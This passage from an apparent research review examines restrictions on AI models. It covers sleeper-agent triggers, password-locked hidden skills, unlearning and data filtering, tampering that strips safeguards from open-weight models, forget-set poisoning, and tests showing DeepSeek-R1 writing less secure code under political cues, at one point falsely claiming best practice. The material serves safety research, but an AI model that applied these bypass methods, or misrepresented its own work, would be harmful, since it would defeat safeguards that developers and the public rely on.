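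Detecting that a trigger has fired may be easier than finding it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple readout of a sleeper agent's internal states scored above 99% at detecting imminent misbehaviour, where guessing would score 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) almost perfectly separated prompts with triggers from those without, in models that switched languages when triggered. But the internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so the backdoor might still work after a developer switched them off.

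### Opening a password lock

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about seven billion weights on four main tasks: programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. They then tried to restore the hidden skills by fine-tuning without the password.

For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked skill. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

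*Sleeper Agents* used the same kind of training but got a different result, probably because the later training acted on a different branch of the rule. Its safety training targeted bad behaviour on prompts where a backdoored model showed little of it. A demonstration gives a locked model a good answer to the kind of prompt it has been getting wrong. Because the skill is already in the weights, the training doesn't need to trigger the hidden branch and only has to stop the model from imitating a weaker one.

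Greenblatt and colleagues also locked different subjects, such as biology, behind different passwords, then fine-tuned the model on 512 demonstrations from one subject. This usually restored performance in the other subjects almost as well as training on demonstrations from all of them, though results varied somewhat between exam subjects. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, training on one also helped to unlock the other. The researchers suggest that the general idea of a correct answer stands out more clearly inside the model than that of a correct answer in biology, so training it to answer correctly in one subject makes it do so in the rest.

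However, the locks with separate passwords were weaker from the start, because the models were less able to keep the subjects separate. Demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked also did little to restore performance in the locked subjects.

Fine-tuning was less reliable when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from an older model, Llama 7B, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them well short of their real ability, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers, which could have underestimated its abilities in the same way.

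Sometimes an auditor has no demonstrations and can only tell whether an answer is correct. Greenblatt and colleagues tested reinforcement learning for this case. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining errors, but worked worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that could solve almost no problems. A model that gets one answer in 20 right has about 32 correct answers per round to learn from, but training has nothing to reward if every answer is wrong. This limit matters most for skills beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write demonstrations for them.

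The locks may also have been unusually easy to open because the researchers added them to finished models. In a toy test with very small models, those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many.

A simple password lock on an open-weight model is nearly useless against anyone willing to fine-tune the model. Customers of a closed model may still get past the lock by finding the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to prevent this.

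### Stronger locks and paid features

Hofstätter and colleagues tried to make a hidden skill harder to bring out in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by combining a password lock with circuit breakers. Clever prompting still revealed the skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked against the strengthened lock on programming tasks. It is easier to nudge a model towards the right one of a few options with a prompt than to restore its ability to write a whole working program. An auditor who tried only multiple-choice questions would therefore overestimate what prompting can reveal.

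Companies might also want locks for commercial reasons. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) considers a chatbot whose customers pay separately for features such as mathematics or programming. It reviews four earlier password-based designs, including those of Greenblatt et al. and Hofstätter et al., and finds that none fully preserved the model's other abilities. Customers could also share passwords, and an attacker might guess one or extract it from the weights.

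Locket controls access to features through the company's server rather than a password. The server attaches an adapter to the model for each feature a customer hasn't bought. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Each adapter is trained to make the model refuse requests for its feature, even when someone disturbs the model's internal states in the way most likely to make it comply.

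When several features were locked at once, the adapters' effects added up and the model began to refuse everything, repeating "sorry" over and over. He and colleagues fixed this by limiting the strength of the combination. If Δ*W* is the combined change to a layer, its norm ‖Δ*W*‖ measures the most it can stretch any internal signal. They set a limit *c* no higher than the norm of the strongest single adapter. Whenever ‖Δ*W*‖ exceeded *c*, they multiplied the change by *c*/‖Δ*W*‖, which reduced its norm to *c*.

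In reported tests, Locket refused every request for a locked feature, let through fewer than 5% of adversarial attempts, and reduced the quality of unlocked features by at most 7%. For most customers, that reduction would be a small loss of quality, not a security weakness.

Locket's main security advantage comes from ordinary access control. It has no secret trigger, so nobody can leak a password or stumble on a string that works like one. But it depends on the company keeping the weights private, because anyone who obtained the original model could run it without the adapters.

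### From planted triggers to ordinary restrictions

In all of these experiments except *Conditional misalignment*, researchers chose a trigger, planted it and confirmed that it worked. When a backdoor works on nearly every triggered prompt, that is because someone tried to make it reliable. The results show that such behaviour is possible and how long it can last under particular kinds of training. They can't show how often refusal training or a filtered data set creates a hidden trigger, because nobody has counted hidden triggers in a sample of ordinary restricted models.

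The same problem affects the detection rates. Reporting that a scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors requires knowing that there were 41, and no such count exists for triggers that arise by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly note that their locks follow one simple condition, while a skill that a model hides for other reasons might depend on context in more complicated ways and be harder to elicit.

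The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues come closest to an ordinary developer's situation because the researchers didn't choose the final triggers, though they chose the harmful training data and so knew which cues to try. Models they trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with or without the cues, which is some evidence that fine-tuning doesn't create the problem by itself. A developer who teaches a model to decline requests for exploits isn't training it on insecure code, unless some was included by accident.

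To measure how often restrictions behave like backdoors, researchers would have to test models that developers had restricted for their own reasons. They would vary the subject or wording around an ordinary task and compare the results with those of an otherwise identical unrestricted model. The closest evidence so far is a report that DeepSeek-R1, a released model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

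## Experiments with removing or withholding knowledge

Fine-tuning can easily unlock a password-locked model because the skill is still in its weights. A developer who wants a more lasting restriction can try to remove the knowledge by unlearning, or filter the training data so that the model never acquires it. In experiments, filtering has withstood attacks much better than unlearning. There is far less evidence about how either method affects useful skills closely related to the dangerous ones.

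### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method of removing it from models, which became known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover material close to the hazardous knowledge, so publishing them gives little help to anyone building a weapon. Unlearning is meant to lower a model's score on WMDP without lowering its score on general exams such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

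RMU needs a forget set of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary texts. It adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = average over the forget set of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² + *α* × average over the retain set of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers the model produces at one chosen layer when it reads a text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's list at the same layer. The double bars denote the distance between two lists. Dang and colleagues describe the target *cu* as a random direction *u*, chosen before training, multiplied by a number *c* that sets how far to push the list in that direction.

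If the forget set contains a paper on influenza and another on smallpox, the first term is smallest when both papers produce the same meaningless numbers. The later layers then can't distinguish the papers, and the model's answers on these topics become useless. The second term penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text. A larger *α* protects the model's general abilities better but leaves more of the dangerous knowledge usable.

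*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without greatly lowering scores on MMLU. But the direction RMU uses as its target can have side effects that a general exam wouldn't show. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers, and the unlearned models also did better on a test of truthfulness. Another direction could presumably change a model's behaviour for the worse.

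Data filtering requires no forget term or target, but it is practical only for a developer about to train a model from scratch. Unlearning modifies a finished model, and an early version of RMU needed to change only three neighbouring layers.

### Hidden or gone

If training changes only three layers, most of the weights stay the same, so the model may still hold the knowledge but be unable to use it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a way to distinguish knowledge that has been removed from knowledge the model still holds but can't use.

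Under a strict definition of removal, a model's weights hold no information about the unlearned answer. For example, if a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its weights should be indistinguishable from those of a model that had learned and then unlearned the other year. This condition is written *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

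Nobody can directly calculate how much knowledge a large model retains after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on 628 questions about some of them, and tested it on 157 questions about the rest. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model improves on facts left out of the retraining, it must have retained them after unlearning.

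Deeb and Roger retrained Llama 3 8B after applying RMU and two other unlearning methods. For every method that preserved the model's other abilities, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. This percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. But 88% is far more than guessing could explain. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that the model lost much of its general knowledge, retraining recovered most of the target facts.

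To check that retraining wasn't just teaching the model to guess, the researchers also gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the randomly generated birthdays. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the birthdays held back from retraining.

The birthday experiments also exposed a problem with how researchers test unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate for two of the three methods was below 35%. Facts from fine-tuning seem easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so testing on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

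O'Brien and colleagues later found stronger evidence of hidden knowledge while testing circuit breakers, which scramble a model's internal states for harmful subjects. They fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the scores of models that had never seen the dangerous material. The protected models must therefore already have had the knowledge rather than learned it from the Wikipedia text.

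Some attacks recover less knowledge. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model treated with RMU scored only 34.8% on WMDP's biology questions near the end of an attack, compared with 65.4% for the untreated model. But this attack trained the model on documents, for just 150 updates at a single learning rate. Deeb and Roger trained on questions in the same format as the test and tried six learning rates. RMU probably looked stronger in the later experiment because the attack was weaker.

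*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred.

### Models that never learned the subject

Most of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues compared are applied to a finished model. Their own filtered models had never learned the subject, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood.

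The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them on WMDP's biology questions, but had to adapt the test first because a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

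The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used roughly 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is a lot in absolute terms, and someone able to run the attack could cheaply run it for longer. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be good training material, since dangerous texts would be harder to collect than the fairly harmless ones they used. How much material an attacker would need is still unknown.

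The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss on tests of non-biology knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text could still affect the models in ways that standard tests miss. The models were also trained too little to compete with other open-weight models of similar size, and they had no chatbot training.

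O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to measure how well the filtered models could use information supplied to them. The models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

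A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use information supplied to it, but this weakness is limited. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right document for a model can usually read it without one. The model could still help by explaining the document or combining it with others. For a closed model, the ability to use supplied information may be an advantage, because a developer could give vetted biologists access to a restricted library while leaving the public with a model that knows little about the subject.

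The researchers also tried training their models on false information about biological threats, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. The method gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it works on precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training text, and less well on general tendencies. When other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. Some hacking knowledge is precise, such as how a particular tool works, but finding a flaw in unfamiliar code also takes general programming skill. A company that filters cyber material, as Moonshot did, can't assume its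 model will be as resistant as these biology models were.

### Twenty-one models under attack

Most open-weight models rely on refusal training rather than on removing or withholding knowledge. Hossain and colleagues tested how well such safeguards survive tampering. The team came mainly from the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The University of Waterloo announced the results on 25 August 2026 in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*.

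The study covered 21 versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The researchers used nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 configurations of each on every model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge exam. Without this condition, some attacks that ruined the model would have counted as successes. The exam score of one version of Qwen fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers tried only to maximise harmful answers.

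At least one attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective method, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, averaged 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker doesn't need an unusual technique. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for its own business could damage them without noticing.

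Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had strengthened against tampering. The version that used a method called TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But its exam accuracy was about 18% even before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model also got more questions wrong.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Defences could help against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned Booster against that attack. Such defences might help a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model and can limit what they do, but they give little protection to a model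 that anyone can download.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* suggests a broader result than the study supports. The 21 models were small, and several were variants of one another. Some were base models, which haven't been fine-tuned as assistants, so they had few safeguards to remove. Part of their increase may come from learning to answer questions properly. However, two larger models gave similar results. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3 32B 0.86.

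The study also didn't test models that lack the dangerous knowledge, so it doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' results. Removing refusals from a filtered model would make it respond to questions about biological weapons, but it would still lack the knowledge to answer them correctly.

### Making a subject hard to learn

Li and colleagues tried to get some of the durability of filtering without training a model from scratch. Their method, gradient sealing, is meant to make a trained model bad at learning a forbidden subject, whether or not it already knows something about the subject.

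Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's errors. The models in the study contain many gates, each of which calculates a number *u* from its input *h* and passes it through a curve called SiLU, written *φ*. The gradient for the gate's weights is

*c* *φ*′(*u*) *h*,

where *φ*′(*u*) is the slope of the curve at *u* and *c* covers the influence of the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 when *u* is zero but only about −0.05 when *u* is −4. If *c* and *h* stay the same, training then changes the gate's weights only a tenth as much.

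The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material and records which gates become more active. It then trains the original model to push those gates towards strongly negative values when it processes such material. Two further terms in the training loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones, much as in RMU.

On WMDP, sealing kept a 7-billion-weight model at 34.1% on the biology questions and 30.2% on the cyber questions near the end of the attack, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% without any defence. Other methods gave most of this protection without sealing. RMU kept the biology score at 34.8%, and the best rival method kept the cyber score at 31.1%. The attack lasted only 150 updates, so the result can't be compared with the 10,000 steps that the filtered models withstood.

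Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about fictional authors that they had never seen. Sealing ranked first or second among the defences in 34 of 36 comparisons, but one of its first places came with a weak result on the largest model, Qwen3.5 9B. In that comparison, the defender and attacker had different material on the same authors. After five passes through the attacker's data, the sealed model scored 92.9 for reproducing the forbidden answers, compared with 90.9 for the model with no defence. Sealing still ranked first because the other defences did even worse.

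Repeated attacks also weaken the seal. In a 2-billion-weight model, sealing lowered the average slope at the selected gates from 0.400 to 0.308, but ten passes of the attack raised it to 0.374, undoing about 72% of the reduction. The sealed model still revealed somewhat less than an unsealed one, though this comparison comes from a single run.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested practical fine-tuning, not retraining with unlimited computing power. Their method also depends on the defender's sample using the same internal pathways as the attacker's material. After training on economics, sealed models performed almost as well as unsealed ones, but economics has little in common with the sealed subjects. The seal could interfere with more closely related training, such as a hospital security team teaching a cyber-sealed model to recognise attacks on its own network.

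### Durability and cost

| Method | Best evidence of durability | How it failed | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Small models kept some safeguards after harmless fine-tuning | Tampering worked on all 21 models in the study by Hossain and colleagues | False refusals |
| RMU | Largely withstood 150 updates in the test by Li and colleagues | Retraining on some of the forgotten facts restored at least 88% of accuracy on other, unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger found | Small on general exams; large when forgotten terms appear in ordinary questions |
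| Circuit breakers | Blocked the use of dangerous information in the prompt | Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid them | Small on general exams |
| TAR | Lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 | The score remained high after tampering | Exam accuracy of 18%, compared with 45% |
| Gradient sealing | Slightly better than RMU over 150 updates | Almost no protection for the largest model when attack and defence data differed | Small on general tests; unknown for learning related subjects |
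| Data filtering | 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens in the test by O'Brien and colleagues | Worked around by putting the information in the prompt | None seen outside biology; unknown for hacking |

Filtering is the only method in the table with evidence of both high durability and few drawbacks, but that evidence comes from one subject and one model size. The results for the other methods come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

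### Traces of what was removed

All the attacks above exploit failed restrictions. Removing knowledge can itself add a weakness if it reveals what the developer wanted to hide. In the clearest example so far, Wu and colleagues recovered deleted passages by comparing versions of a model from before and after the deletion.

RMU could reveal which subject a model was made to forget, though not the missing facts, even to someone without an earlier version to compare. It trains the model to produce nearly the same internal state for any text on that subject, and someone with the weights might notice the unusual uniformity. The model's mistakes could also reveal the subject, since Dang and colleagues found that forgotten terms disrupted answers to unrelated questions. This attack is inferred from how RMU works and has not been demonstrated.

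Revealing that a developer removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology hardly matters, because developers usually announce what they have restricted. It would matter more if a company had deleted records about one patient or details of an unpatched flaw, because the fact that the company wanted them removed could itself be sensitive.

The collection of removed documents is a more practical risk. To filter or unlearn a subject, a developer has to gather the relevant texts, and an attacker could use the same texts to train the knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology forget set this way in their attacks. They decided not to publish the documents that their own filter removed, and researchers must apply for access to the WMDP set. Much of this material is already public, so stealing a collection would mainly save an attacker the work of finding and sorting it. But the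 collection exists only because of the restriction, and developers should protect it as carefully as the weights.

### Attacks through the forget set

If an AI company has its model unlearn personal or copyrighted material on request, someone could abuse the process by requesting the removal of material that other people need. For example, a drug company might claim rights over a page about a competitor's medicine. If the model then unlearned the page, it might start giving wrong answers to questions that mention the medicine, even when the questions are about something else.

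Dang and colleagues' results make this plausible. *The WMDP Benchmark* also warns that a badly chosen forget set will delete too much or too little. But those researchers chose their forget sets honestly, so their results don't show whether a hostile request would get past a company's checks or how much damage it would do. A company could reduce the risk by verifying who made the request and testing the updated model on ordinary questions that contain the affected terms.

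When a developer restricts hacking skill, it normally chooses the forget set itself, so attackers have no request to abuse. But it may take the texts in that set from sites where anyone can publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* built its cyber forget set by searching GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and keeping the most relevant passages. An attacker who knew about such a search could publish attack code mixed with the names of defensive tools, hoping the model would forget how to use those tools. The attacker would have to publish before the search, and the developer would have to miss the trick when selecting passages.

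An attack of this kind would count as an added weakness under the comparison test, because an unrestricted model has no forget set to corrupt. It resembles training-data poisoning, which also threatens unrestricted models, but here the attacker would make the model worse at a task that defenders rely on, without having to teach it any new behaviour.

### The effect on defensive skill

Developers who choose in good faith what knowledge to remove could also damage a model's defensive skills. *The WMDP Benchmark* used "penetration testing", which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, as one of the terms defining dangerous cyber knowledge. Its cyber questions also test whether a model can reason about source code and interpret network traffic, which defenders need to do as much as attackers.

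RMU's retain set may not protect knowledge of secure programming or repair. The researchers had prepared retain sets of harmless biology and security texts but got better results with general Wikipedia text, because texts too close to the forgotten subject could make the model relearn it. The part of the training that used the retain set therefore did nothing specific to preserve secure programming or repair. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing a model's internal states indiscriminately, although related kinds of knowledge overlap in those states. It proposes a method that disturbs them more selectively.

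The experiments on forgetting and filtering described so far don't measure the damage to a model's ability to find and repair flaws in code. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology. Li and colleagues tested cyber knowledge with multiple-choice questions, as did Easley and Farquhar when they used LIRA for unlearning, but a model could lose 20 points on questions about hacking tools and still repair code well, or keep its score and start missing flaws. Deeb and Roger's method doesn't work for a skill like coding, because practising on some programming problems helps with others.

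To test whether withholding offensive security knowledge makes a model worse at repairing code, researchers could train three models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text. The first would learn from everything. The second would have offensive security material filtered out, and the third would lose an equal amount of randomly chosen code and technical writing. The third model is necessary because the second might get worse at repair simply from seeing less code. The researchers could also apply unlearning to a copy of the first model, to compare removing knowledge with withholding it.

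Each model would then write ordinary programs, such as a login page, from requests that don't mention security. Specialists would count the exploitable flaws without knowing which model wrote the code. The models would also search real programs for known flaws, and try both to exploit and to repair the same ones, as in Heldt and colleagues' comparison of attack and defence. Only some of the repair tasks would contain words from the forget set, to show whether those words alone disrupt the unlearned model.

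The test would have to be large. Heldt and colleagues used 209 flaws. A comparison on that many would have a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points if the unrestricted model repaired 80% of them and the two models' results were independent. Detecting a drop of 2 points would take about 3,000 flaws, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same ones.

If the filtered model became worse at attack but repaired flaws as well as the model with random material removed, developers could restrict hacking without weakening defence. If it also became worse at repair, the restriction would make everyone who relied on the model for defence more vulnerable. The researchers could then fine-tune it on examples of repairs alone to see whether it regained the defensive skill without the offensive one.

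## Tests of released models on censored topics and security work

Until someone trains those three models, the best evidence on side effects comes from models already released. Researchers can give such a model an ordinary task, add a detail that touches a restricted subject, and see whether the results get worse. CrowdStrike, an American security company, did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, asking it to write programs for groups and places politically sensitive in China. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, studied a more direct downside of restriction by counting how often chatbots refused to help students defend a network.

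### Political censorship as a restriction

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released the weights of R1 in January 2025. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. R1 refuses some questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and answers others with the government's position. Training a model to refuse a class of questions restricts its capabilities, whether the purpose is to prevent misuse or to comply with censorship rules.

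Part of this restriction is outside the model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. The rest is in the model's weights, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study that found censorship in copies of R1 running on the researchers' own machines, without the app's filters. It also cites another study that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism, so the political training seems to affect more than politics.

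Censorship can also depend on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the model went along with. The model, which Moonshot released in November 2025, went along with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English. Its score in Chinese was similar to the score of R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

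The censorship would become a security weakness if the same training made R1 write less secure software for, say, a Tibetan power station.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full R1, which has 671 billion weights. The company ran the weights directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It prepared 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt told R1 that it was a coding assistant, and most versions also stated who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. These additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security.

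CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations of the system prompt and ran each of 50 tasks five times per configuration, which produced 30,250 responses. A second language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these scores, a human analyst scored 85 randomly selected responses by the same criteria. The second model was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

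With nothing added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for a Western open-source model in the same test, so R1's rate was not unusually high. It rose to 27.2% when the code was for a Tibet-based industrial control system, which runs equipment such as pumps and turbines. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but that is relative to the 19% baseline. The absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra vulnerable program for every 12 requests.

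In one example, R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data insecurely and didn't write valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. It also told the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices. When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, R1 wrote a secure program.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application in a prompt that mentioned several sensitive subjects, including the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. R1 built a working site with accounts and an administrator's page but didn't require anyone to log in, so any visitor could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club website instead, the flaws were milder. The company doesn't report how many times it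 made either request, so it's hard to know how reliable this comparison is.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it noted there that the group was sensitive, planned the program in detail, and then refused in one line. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

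### How strong the numbers are

The refusal result is reliable because the gap between 45% and almost none is far too large to be chance, and recognizing a refusal takes no expertise. The rise in vulnerable code is much less certain, as a rough calculation from CrowdStrike's published figures shows.

Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 responses. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses, and all responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is

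√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375,

or about 3.75 points. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. The observed gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 times as large. If CrowdStrike had tested only this configuration, that would be fairly good evidence, since chance would produce a rise this big only about 1.4% of the time.

But CrowdStrike compared 120 configurations with the baseline. Even if none of the additions had any effect, about 1.7 of them would be expected to look this much worse by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − (1 − 0.014)¹²⁰, or about 82%. They aren't fully independent because they share a baseline, but the conclusion still holds. A gap selected from 120 comparisons would have to be about 13 points to be convincing.

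The 250 responses aren't independent either. They come from only 50 tasks, and if R1 gets a task wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so the sample gives less information than 250 separate tasks would. But CrowdStrike used the same tasks with and without the reference to Tibet, and comparing the results task by task would cancel out some of the variation. An outsider can't tell which effect is larger without the individual results.

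Uren suspects CrowdStrike of picking out its worst results. He notes that it gives a vulnerability rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet, and he assumes those rates were lower. Figures that CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post two months earlier support part of this complaint. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that 22.8% of R1's code for industrial control systems was flawed even when the request named no sensitive group or place.

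| Who the code was for | Vulnerable or flawed code |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system for Islamic State | 42.1% |

If a flaw is defined the same way in both sets of figures, nearly half of the 8.2-point rise came from the industrial control system and only 4.4 points came from Tibet, a gap not much larger than one standard error.

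The jump for Islamic State is much larger and would be hard to attribute to chance, even among 120 comparisons. However, R1 also refused 61% of requests for that group. If CrowdStrike calculated the 42.1% only from the responses that contained code, the figure may rest on about 100 programs, which would make the result borderline. Islamic State is also not mainly a matter of Chinese censorship. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* notes that Western models refuse terrorism-related requests too. If the result is real, ordinary refusal training might also make models write worse code when they don't quite refuse, which would matter for many more models than DeepSeek's.

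CrowdStrike may have stronger evidence than it published. Its list of additions has 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts and nine political endings, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two groups. Combining every general context with every ending gives 108 configurations, and using the 13 organisations alone brings the total to exactly 121. If that was the design, R1 wrote code for Tibet 3,000 times across 12 contexts. The standard error for those responses combined would be only about one point, before allowing for the repeated tasks. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, perhaps based on totals like these. Publishing the average for each ending would largely settle whether the effect exists.

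The judge is a smaller worry. If its mistakes were equally common in code with and without political additions, they would shrink the measured gap. They could create a false gap only if the judge gave worse scores to code that mentioned Tibet, and CrowdStrike doesn't report whether it removed such references before scoring. The human check was also limited to one analyst and 85 responses, while the judge scored tens of thousands.

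CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises its software on the page that presents the study. It stands to gain if companies worry about insecure AI-written code. This is a good reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes an independent test done with a collaborator at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They tested R1 with two of CrowdStrike's most prominent triggers and a neutral control, on 20 tasks with five runs each. A judge model scored the code from 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference. They also saw none when the judge instead answered yes-or-no questions about specific flaws.

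They then ran CyberSecEval 4, a set of tests that Meta built with CrowdStrike. It uses a program to check code for known insecure patterns, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model. Across 282 samples, the triggers again made no noticeable difference. R1 also solved general programming problems normally for a company that promoted Falun Gong, and started to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to terrorism. This is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate, though the tasks and prompts differed.

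These tests were too small to refute CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates of vulnerable code were CrowdStrike's 19% without a trigger and 27.2% with one, a test with 100 responses for each trigger would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level only about 28% of the time. A test with 282 responses would detect it about 64% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 410. The first judge also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. A commenter who read some of the programs agreed that they were wildly insecure. This 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% can't be measures of the same thing, so the judge's strictness affects the absolute figures far more than any political trigger does. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that neither replicator had a security background.

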